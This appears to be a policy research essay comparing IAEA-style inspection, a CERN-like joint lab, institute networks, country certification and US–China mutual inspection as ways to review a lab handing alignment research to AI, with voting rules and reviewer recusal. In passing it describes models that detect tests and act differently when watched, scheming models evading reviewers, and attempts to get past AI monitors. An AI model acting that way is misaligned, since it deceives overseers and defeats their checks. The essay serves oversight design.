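Iraq is the standard example of a country that cheated under inspection. It had accepted safeguards, and inspectors regularly visited its declared sites, but after the 1991 Gulf War they discovered a large undeclared enrichment programme. Until then the IAEA had mostly checked whether declarations were correct. In 1993 it began developing ways to check whether they were also complete, which led to the additional protocol in 1997. A review body with only the IAEA's earlier powers would be easy to fool, because Larkfield could show inspectors an orderly alignment project in one building while its models did the real alignment work in another.

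The inspectors did their job in North Korea. By 1993 their samples suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted, and the Board reported the country to the Security Council. But North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. According to UN News (2025), the agency still had no access in June 2025, but it was monitoring the country from a distance and judged that the reactor at Yongbyon was probably running.

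The case of Iran shows how slowly the IAEA's Board can refer a breach to the Security Council. According to the Arms Control Association, the Board first found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, and it reported Iran to the Council about five months later. It made a second finding on 12 June 2025, over uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined the attack. The Board reported the second finding to the Council fifteen months later, on 9 September 2026, according to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026). Russia and China voted against the resolution, and either can veto action by the Council.

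War explains much of that delay, so fifteen months is too high an estimate for a normal referral. But even five months would be a long time in AI research. In seven months, OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks.

Meanwhile the inspectors have lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. Before the strikes Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%, which contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or about ten significant quantities. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since the strikes, though on the normal monthly schedule they would have checked the uranium about 17 times by mid-November 2026. At a Security Council meeting in October, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, asked for immediate access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In November he told the Board that the past quarter's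 only inspections in Iran had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the United States threatens further attacks. The Associated Press reports that Iran has also objected to a US reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and stressed that the IAEA must keep what it learns confidential. A government that hosts a frontier laboratory could make a similar argument, since a list of data centres would help saboteurs as well as inspectors. Managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits, would reduce that risk but not remove it.

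One idea in the IAEA Board's 2025 finding on Iran is worth copying. The Board said the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", according to a BBC report in the Saudi Gazette. The Board cited Iran's failure to cooperate and did not have to prove that Iran had diverted anything. A review body could likewise refuse a handoff because the laboratory had supplied too little evidence, without having to show that the model was scheming.

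These cases are unusual. By 2022 the IAEA had recorded only six cases of non-compliance (VCDNP, 2022), and most countries cooperate with little resistance. But a review body would exist largely for the difficult cases, because a laboratory or government under intense competitive pressure has the most reason to hide a risky handoff.

### The argument over the nuclear analogy

Critics object to the IAEA as a model for several reasons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, and summarises the objections to doing so. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, companies do much of the research, people disagree about the risks, and the technology changes quickly and unpredictably.

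Belfield replies that training a frontier model is tangible. If trends continue, a single run in 2030 could need five gigawatts of power and tens of millions of H100-class chips. This is a good answer for training runs but a weak one for handoffs, since alignment experiments can need very little compute. Belfield also expects tests of new models to supply much of the evidence missing from disagreements about the risks. That seems reasonable for questions such as whether a model helps people build biological weapons, but less so for alignment, where experts disagree about what the tests show.

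Belfield, writing before the latest crisis in Iran, responds to the charge that the IAEA has failed by saying that most assessments credit it with remarkable success. Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, takes that crisis into account in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* and still likes the idea. He points out that hardly anybody doubted the agency's main conclusions about Iran, yet "bombs are still falling". He concludes that an IAEA for AI may be necessary but would not be sufficient, because agreement on the facts does not settle what to do when a country refuses to follow the rules.

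Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem, which is closer to the difficulty with handoffs. Nuclear inspectors can see large-scale enrichment fairly easily, but it is much harder for them to tell whether a government has decided to build a bomb. AI inspectors might keep track of the ten largest data centres and still miss that a company had switched off a safety feature because it was slowing down automated research. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from a weapon, which left time to negotiate. Brundage thinks the equivalent period for some important changes in AI could be hours or even minutes, though he stresses that nobody knows yet. A laboratory could stop checking its models' results overnight, and a body that relied on occasional visits might not learn of it until the next one.

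Hatz answers the critics differently, arguing that comparisons with nuclear history can be useful even where AI and nuclear technology differ, because they provide concepts, help identify approaches that won't work, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. She is right, but her argument is a reason to study the IAEA and gives little support to copying it.

The NPT requires full safeguards only from states without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states under the treaty, including the United States and China, accept safeguards voluntarily and only at selected facilities, and their agreements allow them to withdraw material, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* shows. Because the United States and China are also the centres of frontier AI development, a review body would have to ask them to accept much more intrusive inspection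 than they accept from the IAEA.

The United States and China might agree to a review body if each thought the other's handoffs were dangerous enough. Hatz's account of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under international control, suggests that the terms would matter a great deal. On one reading, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible only later, when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. If an American laboratory completed a handoff and Washington then proposed a body to review everyone else's, Beijing would have good reason to see it as another Baruch Plan. It would probably be safer to set up the body before either country has a handoff to protect, and to have both make the first submissions.

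## Three other forms: a joint laboratory, a network of national institutes, and mutual inspection

An inspectorate could confirm that Larkfield ran the experiments in its safety case, but somebody else would have to decide whether those experiments justify letting the model choose and judge alignment research. Governments could give that job to a joint laboratory, to the national AI institutes that already test models, or to inspectors from a rival country.

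### A joint laboratory that repeats the experiments

The usual model for a joint laboratory is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve countries founded it in 1954, partly because none of them could easily afford large accelerators alone, and by 2025 it had 25 member states. They pay over a billion Swiss francs a year, roughly in proportion to national income, with Germany paying the most, about a fifth. Each member has one vote on the governing Council but sends two delegates, one to represent its government and one to represent its scientists. The Council sets the budget and appoints a director-general to run the laboratory.

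A review body could copy the way CERN's many member states pay for and govern the expensive equipment they share. But CERN does not inspect anyone and has no authority over physics laboratories in those states, so the body would have to work out for itself how to examine an outside applicant.

CERN's practice of having two teams look for the same particle with separately designed detectors is also worth copying. Both teams, ATLAS and CMS, reported finding the Higgs boson in July 2012. A flaw in one detector would probably not have appeared in the other, so physicists had good reason to believe the result.

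A review laboratory could do something similar with Larkfield's application. Its staff would pick a sample of the alignment results and run the experiments again on their own computers. The quickest way is to rerun Larkfield's code, which would expose invented data, lucky results and some bugs. But if the model can tell from a file name in that code that it is in a test, it will behave just as well the second time. To catch that kind of error, the staff would have to write their own version of the experiment, starting only from the question it was meant to answer. This takes longer and leaves more room for dispute, because when the two versions disagree, Larkfield will say, sometimes correctly, that the reviewers made the mistake.

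The cost depends on what the laboratory repeats. Anthropic's agents used about $18,000 of computing on their project about weak supervisors. At that price per result, repeating 59 of Larkfield's results would cost about $1.1 million, and repeating all 1,000 from a month would cost $18 million. Both figures are probably too high, because the $18,000 paid for a whole project with many experiments.

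Retraining a model costs far more. Reviewers might want to retrain one if Larkfield claims that a change in training made its model honest, since the best test is to train the model with and without the change. Suppose one training run takes 10²⁶ operations, a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and renting the chip costs $2 an hour. The run would then take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. Finishing it in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips. The comparison needs two such runs. A run ten times as large would cost about $1.4 billion, which is close to what all of CERN's members together pay in a year.

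A review laboratory could therefore afford to repeat experiments on finished models but could seldom repeat their training. It would have to use smaller models to test claims about training, then judge how far the results apply to the large one. The need for such judgements is one reason alignment research is hard to check.

The staff would also need Larkfield's model. If they ran it on their own computers, they would need its weights, and over the years the laboratory would collect copies of every applicant's most valuable secret in one building. CERN has much less to protect, because its convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results generally available.

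Hiring would be difficult too. Physicists go to CERN because it has an accelerator no one else has. A review laboratory would have fewer chips than the companies it reviews, would probably pay much less, and would offer a career of repeating other people's experiments. Borrowing researchers from universities for a year or two would help. Most people who work on CERN's experiments are visitors of this kind.

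### A network of national institutes

A network would take much less work to set up, because the institutes already exist. In September 2026, after talks between the United States and China, OpenAI proposed new international standards for AI, as Curi (2026) reported in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*. The proposal, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, lists "building an automated AI researcher, iterating with it on the alignment problem" among the company's goals. So the company proposing the standards is also one of the most likely to hand alignment work to AI.

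OpenAI wants the United States to lead. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, the work would build on the AI safety institutes of ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and national industry bodies would handle the standard-setting, and they would consult developers, independent experts and academics. The standards could cover:

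- how to measure progress towards RSI, and how much of the research inside a company is autonomous
- human oversight, including which automated research processes should trigger an immediate human review
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity

A review body could use all of this. Common measurements would let it apply one trigger to every laboratory, and an agreed list of processes that need human review would come close to defining a handoff. But OpenAI says the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and each government would decide whether to write them into its own law. No one in the network would be responsible for reviewing Larkfield's safety case and giving a decision.

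In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had gone further in the Financial Times, calling for a US-led forum of government representatives and technical experts that could "serve as a governance mechanism over the labs", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Countries and companies that followed its rules would get access to the technology. OpenAI's *AI policy window* also supports compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Either proposal could expand to include a review of handoffs, though neither includes one yet.

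To see how a network might review an application anyway, suppose that Larkfield is an American company. CAISI would examine the safety case and test the model, and the other institutes would read its findings and accept them or ask for more. In an earlier post, OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the company imagined national institutes that "establish shared methods, recognize trusted evidence" and so give governments a common basis for acting together. It also listed what an outside evaluation should disclose:

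- the system tested and the tools it could use
- the methods used to draw out its abilities
- the resources available to the testers
- the checks on the results

Without these details, a British or Japanese reviewer could not tell whether CAISI had tested the model properly or had stopped after a few hours.

The institutes have relevant experience. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute have tested OpenAI's models for dangerous capabilities and examined its safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI says the work led to concrete improvements. Judging whether a model can be trusted to do alignment research is harder, and success at these tests is only weak evidence that the institutes could do it.

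Institutes save work by accepting each other's findings, and some industries require it. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, has the bodies that test products review one another and forbids countries to repeat a test that another has done. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, explain that the ban stops countries from using tests to make the process more onerous or political. A complete ban on repeat tests would be a mistake for handoffs, because institutes that all use the same method are likely to miss the same scheming model. The network could instead share standards for reporting evidence and ask at least one foreign institute to test the most important claims by a different method.

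China is not among the ten countries, so the network as proposed would not cover a Chinese laboratory. The network also has no way to settle disagreements between institutes. If the British institute rejected evidence that CAISI had accepted, Larkfield could go ahead in the United States, and the British government could do little beyond restricting the product in Britain.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

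Under an older proposal, international reviewers would examine national regulators, who would oversee the companies. Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that certifies jurisdictions, usually countries. To qualify, a country would need rules that match the international standards and a regulator able to enforce them. The regulator would then license the country's companies.

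The main model is civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum standards for its 193 member countries. It audits each country's system for overseeing airlines, airports and air traffic, and publishes how well the country complies. If the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds that a country's oversight falls short of these standards, it can ban that country's airlines from flying to the United States. China and the European Union have related policies, so a country whose airlines want to reach the largest markets has to meet at least some of ICAO's standards.

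For AI, certified countries could refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and stop selling them advanced chips. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring countries to impose these restrictions in order to be certified themselves. Punishing a country that breaks the rules would then be the default, and a government would need political will to avoid it rather than to do it, as is normally the case.

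Under this arrangement, foreign inspectors would not need to enter Larkfield's offices, so the US government would worry less about stolen secrets. A national regulator can also react to a violation faster than an international body can. A country too small to run its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies directly. Trager and colleagues set an ambitious timetable in which governments would agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a summit, though writing the standards would take longer.

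Nobody outside the United States would look at Larkfield's application, though. International auditors would check whether the American regulator has good rules, enough skilled staff and a record of enforcing its decisions, but a regulator can have all of these and still approve a bad handoff. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this can happen. The FAA certified the aircraft after letting Boeing employees do much of the checking, and other regulators largely relied on its judgement. Two crashes then killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft in March 2019, two days before the FAA did, and European regulators insisted on their own review before letting it fly again.

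Auditors could reduce this risk by working through a few of the regulator's past decisions again. The Financial Action Task Force, the international body on money laundering, is a precedent because it checks whether a country's rules work in practice as well as whether they exist. But the auditors would find any mistake only after the handoff.

The comparison with aviation also depends on how many countries are involved. Nearly every country has airlines that need to fly to larger markets, which gives those markets leverage over most other countries. Frontier laboratories, however, are mostly in the United States and China. A certification scheme for handoffs would mostly audit two regulators, and other countries would find it very hard to cut off the government behind either one.

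### Rivals inspecting each other

Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces with no central agency overseeing them. Each country could make up to 18 on-site inspections a year, and a joint commission met to discuss disagreements. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026.

*AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) applies a similar idea to AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote it as a scenario in which the US government makes good decisions and other countries behave realistically. It is a recommendation, and the group puts the chance of something like it happening at only 5–20%, according to an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

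In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down together. They track the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres. Each country sends auditors to the other's data centres and chip factories. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, writes in *Introducing Plan A* that the project expects the governments to find about 98.5% of existing chips, and that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop. The hardware would be fairly cheap. 80,000 Hours gives an initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre.

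Plan A has no global regulator. Each government regulates its own companies, and the two governments raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate. Companies publish how they train their models, so a foreign regulator can follow the research almost as closely as the company's own government can. The subtitle of *Total research transparency would be nice* sums up the hope for this openness: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". Other countries eventually join and share in the benefits, but they have hardly any vote.

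Under the plan, if one government objects to something it sees, "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it", according to a passage quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. In the scenario, for example, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it because a safety case based on tests before release would no longer hold for a model that can pick up new abilities afterwards. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain and threaten each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

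Larkfield's application might go much the same way. The American regulator approves it. Chinese inspectors object that people will check only 5% of the results. Officials negotiate, perhaps settling on 20% and a few extra tests. If they can't agree, the matter goes to the presidents.

This review would be thorough in some respects. China has its own frontier researchers, who know how experiments go wrong, and its government has good reason to look for flaws in an American safety case. It also has a reason to report flaws that don't exist, because a refusal slows down a competitor. It seems at least as likely that each government would accept the other's doubtful handoff so that its own could go ahead. Most of the people exposed to a failure live in neither country, and their governments would have little part in the review.

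### How Plan A reaches its final handoff

The path Kokotajlo described in his interview with 80,000 Hours begins with control, which means preventing AI systems from doing serious harm even if they try to. AI systems from other companies monitor each model's work, while separate teams try to get past the monitoring so that engineers can strengthen it. Researchers then spend several years improving the training data and learning to interpret what happens inside the models. In the mid-2030s, governments pause AI progress at about the level of top human experts.

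By then, Kokotajlo hopes, researchers will have models that are honest and cooperative, though not robustly so. They might still behave badly in an untested situation or make a mistake when designing their successors. Vast numbers of these models then work on alignment, perhaps at a hundred times human speed, and look for designs that people can understand much better or even prove safe. Around 2040, once everyone is very certain that the AI systems are aligned, governments give them what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer". He means final control over things like nuclear weapons, so that an AI could refuse to launch them during a coup. People still decide ordinary policy.

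A review body would be most useful earlier, just before alignment research passes to AI. This would happen in the 2030s, because people could not check most of the work of a billion fast AI researchers, and the models' good behaviour would still be uncertain. Plan A appears to leave the decision to hand over this research to national regulators and negotiation, like any other dispute.

The plan does make it easier to refuse a handoff. If the alignment problem remains unsolved, governments can extend the pause, and neither country loses ground to the other by waiting. Kokotajlo says the pause could continue indefinitely, but Alexander's account of the risks makes this look optimistic. He notes that treaties collapse, that chips and algorithms improve until small computers can train dangerous models, and that a government that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might build a dangerous AI after a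 little more than a decade. He concludes that the agreement should achieve its purpose within a decade or two. So regulators would not be under pressure to approve a handoff immediately, but by the late 2030s they might feel a good deal of pressure to approve one soon.

### Objections to Plan A

Researchers at MIRI doubt that the plan would reach trustworthy expert-level models. According to Kokotajlo, they think that by then people would have approved a design that only seemed aligned. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes MIRI's Nate Soares, who expects people working with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers and proceed anyway. Soares still calls the plan the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. He doubts that it would work as written, but thinks an attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to halt AI development.

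Plan A raises much the same concern. It identifies a harmful AI design getting through all the safeguards as the most worrying way the plan could fail. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the world adopts the plan. Inspectors can see everything in a laboratory's logs and still be wrong about what the results mean, so this objection also applies to the other forms of review.

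*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a different complaint, that the plan has elaborate rules for monitoring computing and for destroying new data centres if the deal collapses, but no procedure for deciding what to permit while the deal is in force. The outcome depends on what most nations think is unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout". Governments usually sign agreements to make bargaining more predictable, and the critique cites the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes as an example. It also questions whether any procedure would suit both countries, since each would refuse to let the other, or a third country, cast the deciding vote.

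One of the plan's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be much better than the present one, and invited critics to suggest something better. That is a reasonable defence of the plan as a whole, but a laboratory asking for permission needs to know who will decide and roughly when. If the only alternatives are a phone call between presidents and destroying data centres, most disputes over a single handoff will probably end with the host state doing what it wanted. A written procedure would help but would not guarantee a decision. For example, the World Trade Organization's appeals body stopped functioning in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

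Alexander describes the agreement as trustless, meaning that it should work even if each side expects the other to cheat. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that the two governments would still have to trust the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, the standards of evidence and whoever settles disputes. Standards of evidence are especially relevant to handoffs, because auditors can count chips even if they don't trust their hosts, but they can't judge a safety case until both sides have agreed what would count as a good one.

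Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* considers what happens if the deal breaks down. Data centres would have multiplied in the meantime, so a new race would be much faster than the one the deal prevented. Someone who thinks the original race was 99% likely to end in extinction would consider a faster one hardly worse, but someone who puts the risk at 10% might reasonably prefer no deal. The plan would address this by letting each country destroy the other's new data centres, which is why the scenario puts China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. Mowshowitz quotes Kyle Corbitt, who can't see Canadian voters allowing it.

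Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match its rules. For handoffs this would mean a national review, with Chinese inspectors joining later.

### Comparing the forms

The table includes the inspectorate modelled on the IAEA. Certification has its own row because its reviewers would never see the application. The judgements about skill and independence are rough, as are the set-up times that don't come from a precedent or a published plan.

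| Form | Technical skill | Independence from the host state | Time to set up | When members disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate like the IAEA | Good on chips, records and logs; weak on alignment unless it hires researchers | Fairly high, but inspectors need the host state's permission to enter | Several years; the IAEA took thirteen to settle its model inspection agreement | The board votes and can refer the case to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China have vetoes |
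| Joint laboratory like CERN | Potentially the highest, if it can hire good researchers and get access to the model | High, because many countries pay for it | Perhaps two or three years; CERN's first accelerator started three years after its founding | The council votes on budgets and rules, but a vote can't explain why an experiment gave a different result |
| Network of national institutes | Good on dangerous capabilities, largely unproven on alignment | Low if the others simply accept the host institute's findings; moderate if a foreign institute repeats the main tests | Months for a first joint review, because the institutes exist | Each government decides for itself |
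| Certification of countries | As good as the host state's own regulator | Low for any single application | Six months to agree on a structure, in Trager and colleagues' plan, and longer for the standards | Other countries can restrict trade with the host state |
| Mutual inspection, as in Plan A | High between the United States and China | Very high, but a rival may object for its own advantage or trade approvals | One or two years for the monitoring technology, plus however long the deal takes | Governments negotiate, if necessary between presidents |

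## Choosing members, voting rules and reviewers

Almost any review body needs members, voting rules, and people who can understand a safety case. Two boards that differ in these could reach opposite decisions on Larkfield's application from the same evidence.

### Three possible memberships

The smallest useful membership would be the states that host frontier laboratories or control the supply of advanced chips. The United States and China host most of the laboratories, and Britain has a claim because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, and Japan and South Korea supply other essential equipment, materials and memory. These seven could stop almost any laboratory by withholding chips, and they could probably agree on rules faster than a larger group. But about three-quarters of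 the world's people live elsewhere and would have no say in the decisions, though they share the risk. The seven also have the most to gain from letting their own companies proceed.

Giving Taiwan a seat would be a problem because Taiwan is not a UN member and China would not accept it as a state. The Asia-Pacific forum APEC avoided this problem by admitting "economies" instead of states, and both China and Taiwan belong to it. A review body could do the same.

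A coalition of willing states could start soonest. Without the United States or China it could not compel a leading laboratory to submit anything, so it would have to begin with laboratories that volunteer. It might still do useful work by writing the rules and testing them on a few real applications. The danger is that the United States and China would then stay out on the grounds that they had no part in writing the rules.

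Opening the body to all 193 UN members would give it the best claim to speak for the people at risk. It would also take the longest, since many governments would want something in return for joining. The body's leverage would still come from the few states that control chips, so if they stayed out, it would have very little power over Larkfield.

### Which countries have shown willingness

The clearest request from governments for an international body is in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an appeal led by Finland and Norway. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold.

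A handoff could count as such a threshold, though the call does not mention handoffs. Testing before deployment would miss any handoff that involves no release. Convening governments is also a more limited role than deciding on an application.

Counts of the signatories differ. The 22 leaders who had signed at the launch on 21 September came from 20 countries, because two were Finnish and one was the president of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries plus the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The latest published count appears to be from 28 September, when Eriksen (2026) reported for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*, that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and 22 other leaders had signed. The call was open to further endorsements, so more may have signed since. The signatories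 include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. France had not signed at the launch, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

Signing committed these governments to very little. Malcolm Langford, a law professor at the University of Oslo, told Eriksen that the call contains no treaty, obligation or means of imposing sanctions, and described it as a promise to want to make rules. Støre accepts that international control will not succeed without the United States and China.

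In November France led its own declaration, the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies on 9 November. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also listed nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, was only on the earlier list. Neither list included Google or Meta. The later text also adds verification to the areas where the signatories want immediate results.

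The Paris Call is more relevant to handoffs. The signatories list misalignment and loss of control among the risks to evaluate, and the developers promise ways to shut models down, "including during training and internal use". But they agree to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so Larkfield could sign and still decline a review. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak.

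At least 24 countries have signed one declaration or the other, and Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both. Norway seems the most likely organiser of a coalition. It plans to make frontier AI safety its main focus when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). It has also agreed with Britain to explore closer work on AI testing and seek ways to support each other's initiatives in international forums. That agreement, the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), creates no legal obligations either.

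Support within the UN is wider but vaguer. In September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's high-level week, up from three in 2017 (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. More than 250 delegates attended from governments, companies, AI safety bodies, universities and civil society (谭, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, 2026).

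At the end of the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, backed by credible, independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That deadline would fall about four months before OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. But according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor would have to hold governments to it. A year would also be unusually quick. The IAEA opened in July 1957, about three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it.

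Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said that the summit had heeded the September call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. This is partly true, since participants did urge support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. But according to Xinhua, the summit used its own Call to Action to request more investment in AI capacity in the Global South, and participants also proposed regional pools of chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. A body open to all UN members would probably have to offer something similar, because a seat at reviews of American and Chinese laboratories may not be worth much to a government that cannot test the AI systems its own hospitals use.

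Neither the United States nor China was on the published lists for either declaration. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 the United States was one of two countries to vote against appointing the UN's scientific panel on AI. China is more favourable to international institutions and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, in July 2025, but hosting an organisation is much easier than letting foreigners examine a Chinese laboratory. The two governments have since held talks with each other, so their positions may be less fixed than these statements suggest.

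It would probably be most practical for a coalition to start the body and keep seats open for the United States and China on equal terms. The Netherlands and Japan would be especially valuable founders, because chipmakers depend on their equipment. The coalition could first review an application from a company that volunteers. Anthropic and OpenAI would be the obvious companies to ask, since both signed the Paris Call.

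### How the IAEA Board and the CERN Council vote

The IAEA's 35-member Board is a compromise between power and representation. The outgoing Board picks 13 members each year, mainly the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the agency's full membership elects the other 22 so that every region has seats. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto. The budget needs two-thirds of the votes cast, while most other decisions, including a finding that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, need a simple majority.

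Abstentions don't count, which can determine whether a resolution passes. When the Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, 19 members voted in favour, three voted against, 11 abstained and two did not vote. The resolution passed easily, but it would have failed under a rule requiring two-thirds of all members, or 24 votes.

CERN's Council also decides most matters by simple majority. Appointing a director-general requires two-thirds of all member states, and admitting a new member requires unanimity. In practice, the Council tries to get as close to unanimity as it can on every decision. This suits countries that all want the same accelerator, but it would work badly for a review body because a rival could hold up consensus on Larkfield's application indefinitely.

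### One application under different rules

Suppose Larkfield is American and the review body has a 15-seat board. Nine members think the handoff should go ahead. Six, including China, the host state's main rival, think it should not. The result depends on the voting rule and on whether Larkfield needs the board's approval or may proceed unless the board votes to stop it.

| Rule | Larkfield needs approval | Larkfield may proceed unless the board stops it |
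|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (8 votes) | Approved, 9 to 6 | Proceeds, because only 6 vote to stop it |
| Two-thirds of all seats (10 votes) | Refused, one vote short | Proceeds, four votes short of a stop |
| Simple majority, with a veto for the leading states | Refused by China's veto | Proceeds, and the United States could veto a stop anyway |

The result can change without anyone changing their mind. The default, meaning what happens if the board doesn't act, matters at least as much as the choice between majorities and vetoes. If Larkfield may proceed unless the board acts, its six opponents lose under every voting rule.

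How abstentions are counted could also decide the case. If the rule required two-thirds of the votes cast and two of the six opponents abstained, the nine votes in favor would be enough, because only 13 votes would be cast. Barring both the United States and China from voting would look fairer, but the application would still fail under a two-thirds rule, because eight of the remaining 13 members would approve and nine would be needed.

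The best voting rule depends on which mistake is worse. A wrong refusal delays Larkfield, which can reapply with better evidence, but a wrong approval may be impossible to undo. This favours requiring a two-thirds vote for approval. But China would then need only five allies to block a sound application, and it might find them for reasons unrelated to alignment.

A veto would be worse, since China could refuse every American handoff and the United States every Chinese one, whatever the evidence. But both countries may insist on some protection before they join. The fund that helps developing countries comply with the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has a milder arrangement. If its members can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developed countries and a majority of the developing ones. A review body could similarly require a majority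 of the leading states and a majority of the rest. If there were five leading states, no single one could block an application, but three together could.

None of these rules would stop ten friendly governments from approving a bad safety case. The board should therefore vote only on applications that technical reviewers have already found adequate.

### Finding reviewers without a stake in the result

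Very few people could review handoff decisions well. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the size of the field, estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, and only some of them study the questions a handoff raises. Many work for a frontier laboratory, have worked for one, or rely on one for grants, computing or access to models. METR, for instance, has used free access and computing credits from laboratories, though it does not take payment from them for its evaluations. Its founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute.

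Excluding everyone with such a connection would be a mistake. If only one in ten of the 600 had no ties to a laboratory, the body would choose from about 60 people, most of them with other jobs. Ties can also bias someone against approval. Someone who left Larkfield in protest may want to refuse its application, and someone who owns shares in a competitor could profit if Larkfield has to wait.

Narrower rules on recusal would probably remove most of the problem. Reviewers should sell any shares they hold in frontier laboratories before they start. Anyone who can't, because shares in private companies can be hard to sell, should not sit on any case. People who worked for Larkfield or took its money in the past three years, or who are discussing a job there, should not sit on its case. The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar shortage of experts without conflicts of interest when it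 seeks outside advice on new drugs. It can let someone with a conflict serve if it needs their expertise badly enough, but it must publish the waiver. A review body could do the same and allow, say, one waiver on each panel of seven.

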